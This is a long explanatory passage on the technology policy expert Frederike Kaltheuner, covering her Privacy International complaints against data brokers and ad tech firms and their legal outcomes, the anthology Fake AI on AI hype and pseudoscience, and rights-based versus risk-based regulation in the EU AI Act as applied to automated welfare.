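# Frederike Kaltheuner on AI hype, "Fake AI" and rights-based technology policy

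## Career and early work on data brokers and online advertising

Frederike Kaltheuner is a German technology policy expert who works on artificial intelligence, personal data and the regulation of both. She edited *Fake AI* (2021), a collection of essays on AI hype, meaning publicity that raises expectations of AI beyond what the evidence supports. She has spoken as an expert before the European Parliament, the UK House of Lords and the Belgian federal parliament. People discuss her views on AI partly because she has worked across European technology policy, at campaign groups, a charitable fund, a research institute and the European Commission. In her early work on online advertising, she and her colleagues made accusations against companies, and readers can now compare some of these with the later rulings of regulators and courts.

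According to her biography at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that studies the power of AI companies, Kaltheuner took a liberal arts degree at University College Maastricht, focusing on philosophy and politics, spent 2010–11 as a visiting philosophy student in Istanbul, and holds a master's degree in internet science from Oxford. In 2016 she was a research associate at the University of Amsterdam and a fellow on cybersecurity and platform regulation at two think tanks, the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin and New America in Washington.

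By 2018 she led the Data Exploitation programme at Privacy International, a London group that litigates and lobbies against unlawful surveillance. According to her speaker profile for Privacy Conference 2018, she developed the group's policy positions on data privacy and security. She later became its director for corporate exploitation. In 2018 she and Nele Obermüller published *Datengerechtigkeit* ("Data Justice"), a German-language book about the relationship between data and justice.

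Kaltheuner then held a technology policy fellowship at Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. She went on to be founding director of the European AI Fund (now the European AI and Society Fund), which funds civil society work on AI, and special adviser to a vice-president of the European Commission. According to Human Rights Watch's *Frederike Kaltheuner*, she held both posts before becoming that organisation's first director for technology and rights. She was publishing there by May 2022 and later moved to AI Now. The most recent account of her work is *Frederike Kaltheuner*, from re:publica, a Berlin technology festival where she spoke in May 2026. It describes her as the founder of new possible, a consultancy on technology strategy and regulation, a senior adviser to AI Now on industrial policy and competition in the EU, and a regular commentator for the German edition of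 *MIT Technology Review*.

### How companies build a profile, and what the law asks of them

Profiling is the automated use of personal data to infer or predict things about a person, such as income, health, tastes or movements. Data brokers collect personal data from many sources and sell the data or the profiles they build from it. They buy purchase records and subscription lists, copy public registers, and combine these with browsing histories. Most people in their databases have never dealt with them.

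In *Experian Limited v The Information Commissioner* (2023), the UK's First-tier Tribunal described one such database in unusual detail. Experian is a credit reference agency, which tells lenders how reliably people repay, but it also has a marketing arm. The judges found that this arm held entries on about 51 million people, in effect every adult in the UK. Each entry starts with a name, an address and up to 13 facts. Experian calculates up to 49 more data points from other data and predicts up to 370 more with statistical models, so a full entry consists mostly of predictions. A second product, Mosaic, uses data about postcodes and households to sort households into 15 groups and 66 types. Experian adds the resulting label to individual entries, so a person's label can describe their street more accurately than it describes them. Experian does not regard any of this as data broking, and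 its contracts forbid clients to resell the data to brokers.

Ad tech, the companies and systems that track people online to target and sell advertising, uses more recent data. Privacy International's *Q&A* on the case of Criteo, a French ad tech company, explains how this works. A shop or news site that works with Criteo places a cookie, a small identifying file, in the visitor's browser. Criteo assigns the visitor a number and records which pages they open, how long they stay and what they put in the shopping basket. When the same browser visits another partner site, that site sends Criteo details of its available advertising space. Criteo's software picks the advertisement most likely to interest the visitor and bids for the space in an automated auction while the page loads.

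The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 25 May 2018, requires a lawful basis for these steps but does not ban any of them as such. The two bases relevant to this industry were consent and "legitimate interest". Consent must be freely given, specific and unambiguous. Legitimate interest is looser, but Privacy International's *Why we've filed complaints against companies that most people have never heard of* explains that it has a three-part test. The company must name a legitimate purpose, show that the processing is necessary for it, and weigh it against the rights of the person concerned. Data about health, religion and other sensitive matters requires stricter grounds. Whatever the basis, the company must process data transparently and fairly, keep it accurate and collect no more than it needs. Under Article 14, a company that obtained someone's data from a third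 party must tell that person, unless they already have the information or telling them would take a disproportionate effort. People can also ask for a copy of their data and, in many cases, have it deleted. Regulators can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for serious breaches.

### What Quantcast held on her

In 2018 Kaltheuner used her right to a copy of her data to ask Quantcast, a San Francisco ad tech company that claimed to gather audience data across more than 100 million websites, for everything it had about her. She described the reply in *I asked an online tracking company for all of my data*, an article for her employer, Privacy International.

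One week of Kaltheuner's tracking data took up over 5,300 rows and 46 columns of web addresses, times, IP addresses, cookie numbers and browser details. She could tell from it that at 15:10 on 18 April she had been at her desk reading a news story about facial recognition in Thailand. Anyone with the file could have worked out what she was researching on a given day and found her personal blog.

Quantcast had also predicted her age, gender, education and household income, and the number and ages of any children at home. It had put her into narrower categories too, whose names pointed to the data brokers Acxiom and Oracle, Mastercard, and Experian as suppliers. Some were roughly right. A Mastercard segment linked her with travel to Canada, where she had recently been for work, and with frequent purchases in bagel restaurants, which she traced to one night out. Others were wrong, such as an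 Experian segment that placed her among "World-Class Wealth" and another company's that associated her with buyers of baby nappies. Acxiom classed her as a heavy spender on alcohol at home, which she thought might be because she had once shopped for a birthday party.

Kaltheuner checked the categories in her file against her own life, though one person's file could not yield an error rate and she did not offer one. She could not reconstruct which data had produced which label, or find out whether anyone was using the labels against her. She worried about both accurate and inaccurate profiles. Accurate ones let advertisers reach very small groups at a chosen moment, and her example was an American firm that had aimed anti-abortion messages at women in hospital. Inaccurate ones do damage when somebody relies on them for a decision. She cited an investigation by the campaign group Big Brother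 Watch, which found that police in Durham, in northern England, had fed Experian's Mosaic data into a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Neither example came from her own file, so the article's evidence of harm is second-hand. She returned to the gap between a person and their profile in "Who am I as data?", an essay in *Fake AI*.

In the article, Kaltheuner also disputed the claim that she had agreed to all this. Quantcast sold websites a consent window with a prominent "I accept" button. To see what accepting meant, she had to click a tiny link and then a second one, which opened a list of hundreds of companies. Quantcast advertised a consent rate of 90 per cent. Kaltheuner took the figure as a measure of how effectively the design influenced people, and argued that consent of this kind could not meet the GDPR's standard. The figure alone does not settle the question, since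 indifferent users would also produce a high rate, but it is also weak evidence of the informed consent that a company must prove.

### Seven complaints and their outcomes

On 8 November 2018 Privacy International filed complaints against seven companies. According to its *Data Protection Authorities (ICO, DPC and CNIL)*, the complaints against Acxiom, Oracle and the credit reference agencies Experian and Equifax went to the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The complaint against the ad tech companies Criteo, Quantcast and Tapad went to the ICO, Ireland's Data Protection Commission and the French regulator, the CNIL. According to Privacy International's *Challenge to Hidden Data Ecosystem*, the evidence consisted of more than 50 requests for personal data, along with the companies' privacy policies and marketing material. Privacy International acknowledged that it had mostly what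 the companies chose to say about themselves, and it wanted regulators to investigate the rest.

Its central legal claim was that neither consent nor legitimate interest could justify what the companies did, and that wanting to profit from personal data is not by itself a legitimate interest. It also objected that some of them seemed to treat inferred and predicted data as non-personal, even when it was linked to a unique identifier. If that were right, the law would cover only the 13 facts in an Experian entry and not the 370 predictions.

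Ailidh Callander, a Privacy International lawyer, presented these arguments to the press on the organisation's behalf. Kaltheuner made a broader statement, warning that without action "data will be used in ways that people cannot now even imagine". *Privacy Activists Take On Oracle and Equifax Over Shadowy Profiling* (Meyer, 2018) reported the companies' replies in *Fortune*. Criteo said that it had answered a questionnaire from the group in May and heard nothing more until it learned of the complaint, and that it had "complete confidence" in its privacy practices. Experian said it believed its services complied. The other five declined to comment or had not answered by publication.

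Privacy International's case page lists no outcome for three of the seven companies, Acxiom, Oracle and Tapad. Equifax changed its practices and withdrew some products, after which the ICO took no further action against it. The Data Protection Commission (2019) opened a statutory inquiry into Quantcast on 2 May 2019, expressly because of the complaint, to examine its profiling, its transparency and how long it kept data. The case page lists no decision in that inquiry. Only the Criteo and Experian cases reached the courts.

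The Criteo case ended largely in Privacy International's favour. The Austrian privacy group noyb had also complained, and in June 2023 the CNIL fined the company €40 million. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, listed five breaches in its summary of the decision, *Personalised advertising*: Criteo could not prove consent, did not inform people properly, gave incomplete answers to requests for data, did not honour withdrawals of consent or requests for erasure, and lacked an adequate agreement with its partner sites. More than half of the partner sites that the CNIL tested did not collect valid consent, and Criteo had no mechanism for detecting this. When people asked for deletion, Criteo stopped showing them targeted advertisements but kept their data to improve its algorithms. The CNIL had first proposed a fine of €60 million, but reduced it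 after Criteo pointed to a profit of only €10 million in 2022. Criteo called the final sum "largely disproportionate", as Bloomberg Law's *Criteo Fined €40M by France's Data Protection Watchdog* (2023) reported, and appealed.

On 4 March 2026 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected the appeal. Criteo had argued that its numbers were pseudonyms and that it could not tell whom they belonged to. According to noyb, the court replied that data counts as anonymous only if the risk of identifying someone is insignificant, and that Criteo could cross-reference a lot of information for each number. PPC Land's *France's top court upholds Criteo's €40M GDPR fine* (2026) quotes the data lawyer Peter Craddock, who pointed out that the court found "at least some" of the people identifiable but upheld the whole fine with reference to all 370 million identifiers. He would have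 preferred the regulator to test a random sample. His point about the size of the fine is fair, but it does not affect the findings on consent and deletion. Privacy International, by contrast, complained that the CNIL never asked whether anyone can give informed consent to hundreds of companies at once, which Kaltheuner had questioned in her article.

Experian's case ended differently. In October 2020, after a two-year investigation to which Privacy International's complaint was one contribution, the ICO ordered the company to notify everyone whose data it used for marketing and to stop using credit reference data for that purpose. Experian appealed. In February 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to the regulator's decisions, struck out most of the order. It found one continuing breach, which was that about 5.3 million people had never received a privacy notice, and held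 that the expense of sending one did not excuse this. But it held that Experian's privacy information was clear enough for people who chose to follow the links. It also saw some benefit in screening poorer people out of credit offers, since this spares them refusals that could damage their credit scores. The remedy is unclear, because the tribunal said in its reasons that notifying the 5.3 million people now would be disproportionate, but its substitute order required notices to people whose data came from the open electoral register and two other public sources.

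The ICO appealed in turn and lost on every ground. In *The Information Commissioner v Experian Limited* (2024), the Upper Tribunal described the earlier decision as "neither well-structured nor particularly well-reasoned" but found no error of law in it. The ICO (2024) called the result regrettable and announced in May 2024 that it would not take the matter further.

The Experian rulings are the most serious challenge to this early work. The First-tier Tribunal accepted that the scale of the profiling would surprise people, but found that the worst likely outcome for them was a marketing leaflet. Kaltheuner had been concerned about what happens when a profile is used outside marketing, as when Durham's police used Mosaic. She and the tribunal disagree less about the facts than about whether to judge a profile by its usual use or by the uses it makes possible. The tribunal's approach is easier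 to apply in court because it requires evidence only of what has happened, but it is of little use to someone who, like Kaltheuner with her Quantcast file, cannot find that out.

Privacy International got quicker results from a technical test. In December 2018 it reported that a number of popular Android apps, including Spotify, Duolingo and TripAdvisor, sent personal data to Facebook the moment a user opened them, before the user had consented and even if the user had no Facebook account. Chuen and Guzmán (2019) report in *Building Collective Momentum to Challenge the Ad Tech Industry* that the group published a legal analysis with the findings and wrote to the app makers, the press took up the story, and several of the apps stopped sending the data within months. This happened without a regulator's ruling, so the apps that kept sending data were not bound by one. By comparison, the complaint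 against Criteo took more than four and a half years to produce a fine, which was upheld on appeal nearly three years later.

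## The anthology "Fake AI" and its argument about AI hype

At Privacy International, Kaltheuner worked on whether companies may predict things about people without telling them. In *Fake AI* (2021), she turned to whether many of these predictions can be right at all. Meatspace Press published the 206-page collection under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it for non-commercial purposes, and the Mozilla Foundation supported it through her fellowship. The book has 23 contributors. Kaltheuner wrote the introduction and one essay, "Who am I as data?", and interviewed Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist whose 2019 talk on "AI snake oil" had gone viral.

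### What counts as fake

In the introduction Kaltheuner complains that people use "hype", "snake oil" and "pseudoscience" interchangeably. Hype is exaggerated publicity. Gemma Milne, the science writer who gives the book's fullest definition, adds that hype works through excitement or fear, which stop people from examining a claim. A hyped product may still do something useful. James Vincent, a reporter at The Verge, recalls a toothbrush that a company advertised in 2017 as having "embedded AI". It recorded when, how long and roughly where its owner brushed, and an app then advised more brushing or less. The company had announced a nearly identical toothbrush in 2014 and called it "smart".

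AI snake oil is a commercial product that does not, and perhaps cannot, do what its seller claims. Narayanan's main example is software that rates job applicants from a video of how they talk. AI pseudoscience consists of scientific claims that rest on unsound assumptions, such as the claim that a photograph of a face reveals criminality. Good evidence that a product works could in principle refute the charge of snake oil, but a good test score would not refute the charge of pseudoscience, because a program could sort photographs of convicts from other photographs without detecting a disposition to crime. Narayanan uses a separate label, "misguided research", for careful work that helps nobody in particular, and he applies it to much election forecasting.

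### From a loose word to a false accusation

Kaltheuner begins by arguing that the term "AI" is used too loosely. Computer scientists use it for a set of related techniques, but the public uses it for almost any software that finds patterns in large data sets and makes predictions from them. Narayanan adds that companies now sell as AI what they would have called regression twenty years ago, and skip the tests a statistician would use to check whether it works. Because one word covers all these systems, success at one task makes software for other tasks seem more credible. By 2021 software could recognise objects in pictures about as well as people could. Kaltheuner argues that this was no evidence that software could predict crime or job performance, though the public and policymakers often took it as such.

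Buyers have their own reasons to believe what AI sellers claim. An employer with a thousand applications for two posts wants a ranking, and Narayanan thinks existing hiring methods are so poor that even "an elaborate random-number generator" may improve on them. Sellers can show fairly easily that a tool reduces some measurable bias, but it is much harder to show that the people it picks do better work than those it rejects, and he suspects many buyers would rather not know. Governments buy snake oil too, he says, because their procurement departments lack the expertise to judge it. Kaltheuner suggested a general rule, that snake oil thrives where a market is broken or people want a certainty that does not exist. Narayanan declined to generalize that far and preferred to look at each field separately.

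Better-informed buyers would not solve the whole problem if Milne is right about why hype persists. She argues that hype creates value regardless of its substance, because it brings investors to start-ups, better laboratories to researchers and funding to campaign groups. The people best placed to correct an exaggeration therefore often benefit from it.

The harm falls on the people whom the systems judge. Kaltheuner mentions people who fail to get a job or cannot cross a border, and who often have to prove that they are who they say they are. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, defines "Cheap AI" by this imbalance, in which its makers risk at most their reputations while people at the margins of society may lose their liberty. She cites three known cases in which police wrongly detained Black men after errors by facial recognition software. Birhane also objects to withholding judgement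 until somebody has tested a system's accuracy, because waiting treats a bigoted assumption as a respectable hypothesis and leaves the product in use. Her objection is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the seller, but a poor reason to give up testing, on which Narayanan's case against snake oil depends.

Deborah Raji, who studies the auditing of algorithms, describes MiDAS, a system Michigan used to look for fraud in unemployment claims. By her account, it led to false accusations against more than 20,000 people, had an error rate of 93 per cent and stayed in use for at least three years, until several lawsuits challenged it. She blames uninspected data, while the system's creators cited the difficulty of moving from an older computer system. Raji does not define the error rate, but it is presumably the share of fraud findings that proved wrong.

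MiDAS does not fit the book's categories well. The idea that records can expose a false claim is sound, and Raji does not show that exaggerated publicity led Michigan to adopt the system. She focuses instead on workmanship, arguing that algorithms harm people far more often when they fail than when they work too well, and that engineers should be accountable for them as bridge builders are for bridges. Raji had worked on a machine learning team that released models at a client's request even after a live pilot had failed.

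Kaltheuner finally turns from individuals to policy, arguing that widespread belief in fake AI may send resources to the wrong places. She gives no figure for this, and it is the least developed part of her argument. Two other essays also address the problem. In one, Fieke Jansen and Corinne Cath examine the algorithm registers that Amsterdam and Helsinki launched in September 2020, which are websites listing the AI each city uses. Each register had five entries, all voluntary. Neither mentioned known uses in welfare or policing, and Amsterdam's entry on crowd monitoring omitted police trials of facial recognition in the same places. Jansen and Cath conclude that such safeguards can add to the hype, because they give the impression that the city has dealt with the harms and don't address whether it should use a system at all. The registers were very new, so their short length proves little,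 but the choice of what to omit is harder to excuse.

Aidan Peppin, then at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues that if governments and companies ignore public resistance to harmful AI systems, that resistance may also block useful ones. He compares AI with nuclear power, for which support and investment fell sharply after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. He concedes that opinion and investment moving together does not show that one caused the other.

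### Can software detect who someone is?

In "Who am I as data?" Kaltheuner returns to the file she had obtained from Quantcast. She notices that the company's guesses about her served a different purpose from those of, say, a camera that supposedly recognises an ethnic group, and distinguishes two approaches.

Advertisers take what she calls the pragmatic approach. They do not care whether somebody "truly" is a woman. They use "woman" as a label for people whose clicks and purchases resemble one another, an idea she takes from John Cheney-Lippold's book *We Are Data*, and the label is good enough if it raises sales. Under the essentialist approach, the prediction is supposed to be true of the person. Her examples include security cameras said to pick out Uyghurs in a crowd and immigration authorities that use voice recognition to infer nationality from an accent. Pragmatic labels may end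 up being used where accuracy matters, such as in immigration enforcement, which is the same danger she had raised over Durham police's use of Mosaic.

Kaltheuner categorically rejects the essentialist approach. It is "impossible to detect someone's gender, ethnicity, or sexual orientation using AI techniques", she writes, and more data or better AI would not help. She argues that identity is not an observable property like colour or shape. People work it out in dealings with others, it can change, and the categories themselves have a history. A system's designers must choose a set of categories before they train it, so the system can only sort people into those categories. The argument is strongest where law defines the category. Nationality is a legal status, which an accent cannot settle. Crime is also defined by law, so a "criminal face" would have to change whenever parliament amended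 the criminal code. She concludes that regulators should set red lines by banning some uses of AI outright, a demand that later figured in the dispute over the EU AI Act.

Sexual orientation is a harder case for her, because researchers have published evidence that software can predict it. *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (Wang and Kosinski, 2018) reported Stanford research that had already caused an uproar in 2017. The study used 35,326 photographs from a US dating site. Existing face recognition software turned each face into a list of numbers, and a model learned from these to distinguish people who described themselves as gay from people who described themselves as straight. Given one gay and one straight person, the model correctly identified which was which 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Random guessing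 would be right 50 per cent of the time, and human judges did little better than that.

These figures are easy to misread. In *Author Note*, a reply to their critics, Kosinski and Wang imagine 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and a model as good as theirs that ranks all the men by their probability of being gay. The outcome depends on how many of the top-ranked men one labels gay. The first three columns below are from their example, and the last two follow by subtraction and addition.

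| Men labelled gay | Correctly | Wrongly | Gay men missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 61 | 62 |
| 30 | 23 | 7 | 47 | 54 |
| 100 | 47 | 53 | 23 | 76 |

Some critics objected that calling every man straight would be right 93 per cent of the time, more often than the model's 91 per cent. Kosinski and Wang accept the comparison and reply that raw accuracy is a poor measure. They need not have accepted it, because the 91 per cent was measured on pairs of men, not on a whole population like the 93 per cent. If the model labels only the 30 men it ranks as most likely to be gay, it makes fewer errors than calling everyone straight.

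*Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* makes the stronger objection, disputing the claim that the key differences the model learned lie in facial structure. Some are superficial, such as the eyeshadow that the "average" straight woman in the sample appears to wear. Kosinski and Wang themselves report differences in make-up, facial hair, clothing and baseball caps. These are partly a matter of choice and vary with time and place, so a model that relies on them has learned how some Americans presented themselves on a dating site.

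They reply that the model did about as well on photographs from Facebook, and that human judges found the dating photographs no easier than standardised laboratory pictures. They also list two replications, from 2019 and 2022. The Facebook test is good evidence that the result was not specific to one website, but people wear make-up and caps on Facebook too, so it does not isolate the shape of the face. The test with human judges is even weaker evidence, because the study's main finding is that software picks up cues that people miss. Kaltheuner complains that the sample was entirely white and that the labels allowed only gay or straight, but they answer that the result still holds for the groups they studied. They expect it to extend to other ethnicities but had not shown this.

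Kaltheuner's word "impossible" is too strong if "detect" means predicting better than chance how someone describes themselves, but a narrower version of her argument holds. The model's only information about orientation came from what users had written about themselves, so its output gives no independent grounds for overruling a person who disagrees. In her terms, the model does pragmatic sorting, and the mistake is to treat its output as the truth about somebody.

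A persecutor may not care about the distinction, however. A list on which 47 of 100 names are correct would be too unreliable to establish anything about any one man, but it would still be dangerous if a hostile police force had it. Kosinski and Wang therefore present their work as a warning. Narayanan rejects that defence in his interview with Kaltheuner. He says that publishing a software flaw helps because programmers can fix it, whereas people can hardly protect themselves except by disappearing from the internet. He also says the paper gives repressive governments a scientific pretext.

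### How well anyone can predict a life

Narayanan's case against predicting social outcomes is empirical and rests mainly on the Fragile Families Challenge. He told Kaltheuner that no team in it had produced predictions "significantly better than random". *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020), which Narayanan co-authored, reports the results.

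The organisers used a study that had followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000. They gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years up to the child's ninth birthday. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and "grit" (perseverance), the household's material hardship and whether it had suffered eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. They saw the outcomes for half the families, built their models on these, and predicted the rest. The organisers scored them by

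R² = 1 − (squared error of the model ÷ squared error of predicting the average for everyone).

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. One winning team likewise described its predictions as at most 20 per cent better than the average (Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues, 2019, *Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff*). Because the 20 per cent refers to squared errors, the typical error in grades fell by only about a tenth.

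Narayanan's word "random" is therefore imprecise. Predicting the average is much better than guessing, since somebody who drew each answer at random from the real outcomes would score about −1. The best models also clearly beat the average for two of the six outcomes. His other remark to Kaltheuner, that machine learning hardly improves on a simple regression with a few variables, is better supported. A model with four variables, three about the mother and one an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it, did only slightly worse than the winners and better than many entries. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that the R² values for the three yes-or-no outcomes are hard to compare, because 21 to 23 per cent of families experienced a layoff or job training but only 6 per cent experienced an eviction.

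*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that the enormous improvement in AI since the 2017 Challenge would change much. It divides the expected squared error of any prediction into two parts. Learning error is the distance between the model's prediction and the true average for people who look identical in the data, and better methods or more cases can reduce it. Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among those identical-looking people, and no algorithm can reduce it without different data or a different question.

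Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out where the spread comes from, many of them chosen because their children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. One girl's father died after the last survey available to the model. A boy with a predicted grade average of 3.15 reported 1.75 for a term in which he attended online school from the basement and often played video games instead. Another girl did better than expected partly because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning, which no survey had asked about. The researchers did not find a handful of missing questions that would have fixed the predictions. Forty interviews cannot show how much of the total error is of each kind, so they do not prove that a newer model would fail, but no model could have predicted the death of a parent in the intervening years.

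Low accuracy also does not settle whether to use a prediction, since people predict badly too. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing judges' bail decisions with a machine learning model could cut pre-trial detention by 40 per cent with no increase in crime. Critics of snake oil will miss such cases if they compare software only with perfection and not with human decisions.

By 2026 AI systems had become strong forecasters of public events, but that is a different task from predicting a child's outcome in the Challenge. An election forecaster can read new polls and news until shortly before the vote, and much of the relevant information is public. In the Challenge, the information about each child stopped six years before the outcome, and the events that decided the outcome often happened inside one household, where nobody was recording them. Success at forecasting public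 events is no evidence of success at predicting children's outcomes, and assuming otherwise would repeat the error Kaltheuner describes.

### If the systems improve, and if critics exaggerate

Some of the book's criticism is now dated. Andrew Strait, a former content moderator at Google, describes how Facebook and YouTube handed many moderation decisions to software early in the Covid-19 pandemic. On Facebook, removals of child exploitation and self-harm material then fell by at least 40 per cent. That drop was strong evidence about the tools of 2020 but is of little use for judging those of 2026. Kaltheuner's introduction is also dated, because she placed 2021 on the downward slope of the hype cycle, shortly before the much larger boom in generative AI.

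Narayanan had already answered this by separating complaints about accuracy from complaints about bias and about the application itself. His example was software that guesses a taxi passenger's gender to choose an advertisement, and he said that one should first ask why anybody needs it. Kaltheuner's objection to identity prediction is also about the application itself, so a better model would not answer it. But anyone who relies on this objection has to defend a view about what people are entitled to decide for themselves, and can no longer win the argument by showing that the product does not work.

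Critics can spread hype too. Warning people that software can read their secrets advertises the software, and Kaltheuner comes close to this when she calls some of Quantcast's inferences "eerily accurate". Mockery may not help either. Vincent put "embedded AI" in quotation marks and wrote that the toothbrush "claims" to have it, but he later felt that all the coverage of such gadgets, critical or credulous, had only added to the confusion. Milne's remedy is "more boring AI", with cautious claims and open uncertainty, and it applies to critics as well. The book's own claims are not always so cautious. Kaltheuner calls fake AI "rampant" and Narayanan says that "much" of what companies sell as AI is snake oil, but neither gives a figure.

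### Reception

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fake AI, pseudoscience, snake oil and hype* (2022) records a discussion of the collection between Kaltheuner and five contributors at Oxford in February 2022. Two contributors have since developed related arguments in their own books. Narayanan published *AI Snake Oil* with Sayash Kapoor in 2024. The New Republic's review, *AI Scams Are the Point*, criticizes the technology industry for training the public to use one term for wildly different systems, and another reviewer, Boulter, calls AI an "authoritative, and yet ambiguous category". Both reviews make a point similar to the first step of Kaltheuner's argument, but they aren't evidence of her influence, and Narayanan's talk predates her book. Alex Hanna, who co-wrote the essay on benchmark data sets in *Fake AI*, later wrote *The AI Con* with Emily Bender. In a passage that Eye magazine quotes,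 they attack the "mad dash towards ever-larger models" and the energy these consume.

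## Rights and risk in the EU AI Act, tested on automated welfare

Shortly before she called for red lines in "Who am I as data?", Kaltheuner welcomed Google's 2020 decision to drop gender recognition from an image-analysis tool. She thought neither a company's good decision nor rules that only set standards for using AI were enough. She wrote that protecting people from AI pseudoscience was about far more than making AI accountable, explainable, more transparent and less biased. Most of the EU AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, pursues those four aims.

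### How the Act sorts uses of AI

The Act is risk-based, meaning its rules get stricter as the estimated risk of a use rises. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Article 5 bans a short list of uses. Annex III lists high-risk uses in fields such as hiring, policing and public benefits, and AI in some regulated products is high-risk too. For chatbots, deepfakes and a few other uses, companies mainly have to tell people that AI is involved. Most other uses carry almost no new duties.

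The European Parliament and the member states wrote these lists, but the provider (the company or agency that develops a system) works out where its product belongs. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine its data for bias, document how it works and design it so people can override it. The provider of benefit software then checks its own compliance and signs a declaration. A welfare agency that buys the software has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, and tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them.

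Rights-based regulation starts from what people are entitled to and gives them remedies when a system violates their rights. A rights-based AI law would ban any use that is incompatible with a right, however accurate the system. For other uses, the agency would have to justify using the system before it started, and anyone it wronged could demand a ruling from a regulator or court. *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* treats the GDPR as an example of rights-based regulation and argues that the AI Act protects human rights less effectively because it departs from that approach.

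The difference matters most when errors are rare. In January 2021 France's benefits agency updated the software that calculates housing benefit, and it later admitted delays or errors for 1 to 2 per cent of about six million recipients. Human Rights Watch's *How the EU’s Flawed Artificial Intelligence Regulation Endangers the Social Safety Net* (2021) puts that at 60,000 to 120,000 people. The agency took €110 from one woman's payment, and her account showed a debt of €1,400. A caseworker recognised the software error but could not correct it in the system, so she borrowed from friends and cut back on food. A lower error rate would have made her case less likely, but it would not have helped her get the money back.

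### Human Rights Watch's case against the draft

Kaltheuner's known argument for red lines is in *Fake AI*. There is no known later statement by her on the Act's choice between rights and risk from her years at Human Rights Watch. The articles on her profile there date from May to December 2022, and none mentions the Act in its title. The organisation published its main report on the draft in November 2021, when she was probably still at the European AI Fund, where she worked that year according to *Fake AI*. re:publica listed her as Human Rights Watch's technology director in 2022, and by May 2024 her profile described her as the former director. The organisation's 2023 statements therefore probably date from her time there, but they don't show what she wrote herself.

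Human Rights Watch argued in its 2021 report that the draft's ban on social scoring missed the scores that governments already used. The draft prohibited public authorities from scoring people's "trustworthiness" in one part of life to penalise them in another. Human Rights Watch thought this was aimed at a single score that would govern a person's whole life. SyRI, a narrower Dutch system, combined records on work, benefits, debts, education and housing to estimate the risk of fraud, mainly among residents of low-income neighbourhoods.

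Austria's employment service used an algorithm to predict job seekers' prospects and gave priority to people with middling prospects. Researchers and campaigners found that the algorithm gave lower scores to women over 30, women with childcare obligations, migrants and people with disabilities. Checking the data for bias would not necessarily help, because the predictions might accurately describe a discriminatory labour market. The service would then give people less help because employers discriminate against them. A better model would not answer this objection, just as it would not answer Kaltheuner's objection to identity prediction. The Austrian government argued that ordinary job support makes little difference to people with very poor prospects and that another agency could help them more. Human Rights Watch gives no figures on how people fared after such referrals.

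The report also objected that providers could approve their own systems and that people who lost benefits through software errors had no direct claim against those providers. It recommended a ban on fraud scores based on past behaviour, a strong presumption against using algorithms to delay or deny benefits, published human rights impact assessments, and a right of appeal. In October 2023 Human Rights Watch addressed scoring again with two digital rights groups, La Quadrature du Net and EDRi. Its *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Ban Social Scoring* (2023) cites investigations in five countries and calls for a stronger prohibition on social scoring.

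### Two wages in one month

Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, falls outside EU law, but Human Rights Watch used it as a warning. The system recalculates each claimant's payment every month from the wages received in a fixed assessment period. Some claimants, such as parents, may earn a certain amount before deductions start, called the work allowance. At the time of the court case described below, the benefit fell by 63p for every pound above it:

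benefit = maximum benefit − 0.63 × (wages in the period − work allowance).

The payment can't fall below zero, and wages below the allowance don't reduce it. Suppose, in round figures, that a mother is entitled to at most £1,200, has an allowance of £500 and earns £1,000 a month, payable on the 1st. Her assessment period is the calendar month. When 1 June falls on a Saturday, her employer pays her on Friday 31 May, so she receives two wages in May and none in June.

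| | Wages counted in May | Benefit for May | Wages counted in June | Benefit for June | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid on the 1st of each month | £1,000 | £885 | £1,000 | £885 | £1,770 |
| June's wage paid a day early | £2,000 | £255 | £0 | £1,200 | £1,455 |

She earns the same amount either way but loses £315, because she cannot use June's allowance. One payment falls by twice that much, from £885 to £255, and she has to cover the gap until the next. According to Human Rights Watch, the government chose this method because it was easier to automate and cheaper to run. In June 2020 the Court of Appeal found the refusal to fix this problem irrational and ordered a remedy, but only for a limited group of claimants.

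Whether this counts as AI depends on the version of the Act. The 2021 draft defined AI so broadly that Human Rights Watch took it to include simple rule-based calculations. Later that year, news leaked that the member states wanted a narrower definition, and Access Now, a digital rights group, joined more than 110 organisations in asking for a broad one. The final Act covers systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. Its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Universal Credit formula is such a rule, so the Act would not cover it even in an EU country. The French housing benefit calculation is probably excluded too.

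A rights-based law with the same definition of AI would have the same gap. Human Rights Watch's demands would help only if they applied to automated decisions in general, as the GDPR's restriction on fully automated decisions already does. An agency would then have to examine in advance how its formula treats people whose paydays move, and publish the result. A right to human review would achieve less, because an official applying the same regulations by hand would also calculate £255. The claimants needed to challenge the rule itself, which ordinary administrative law in the UK allowed them to do.

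### What the final law bans

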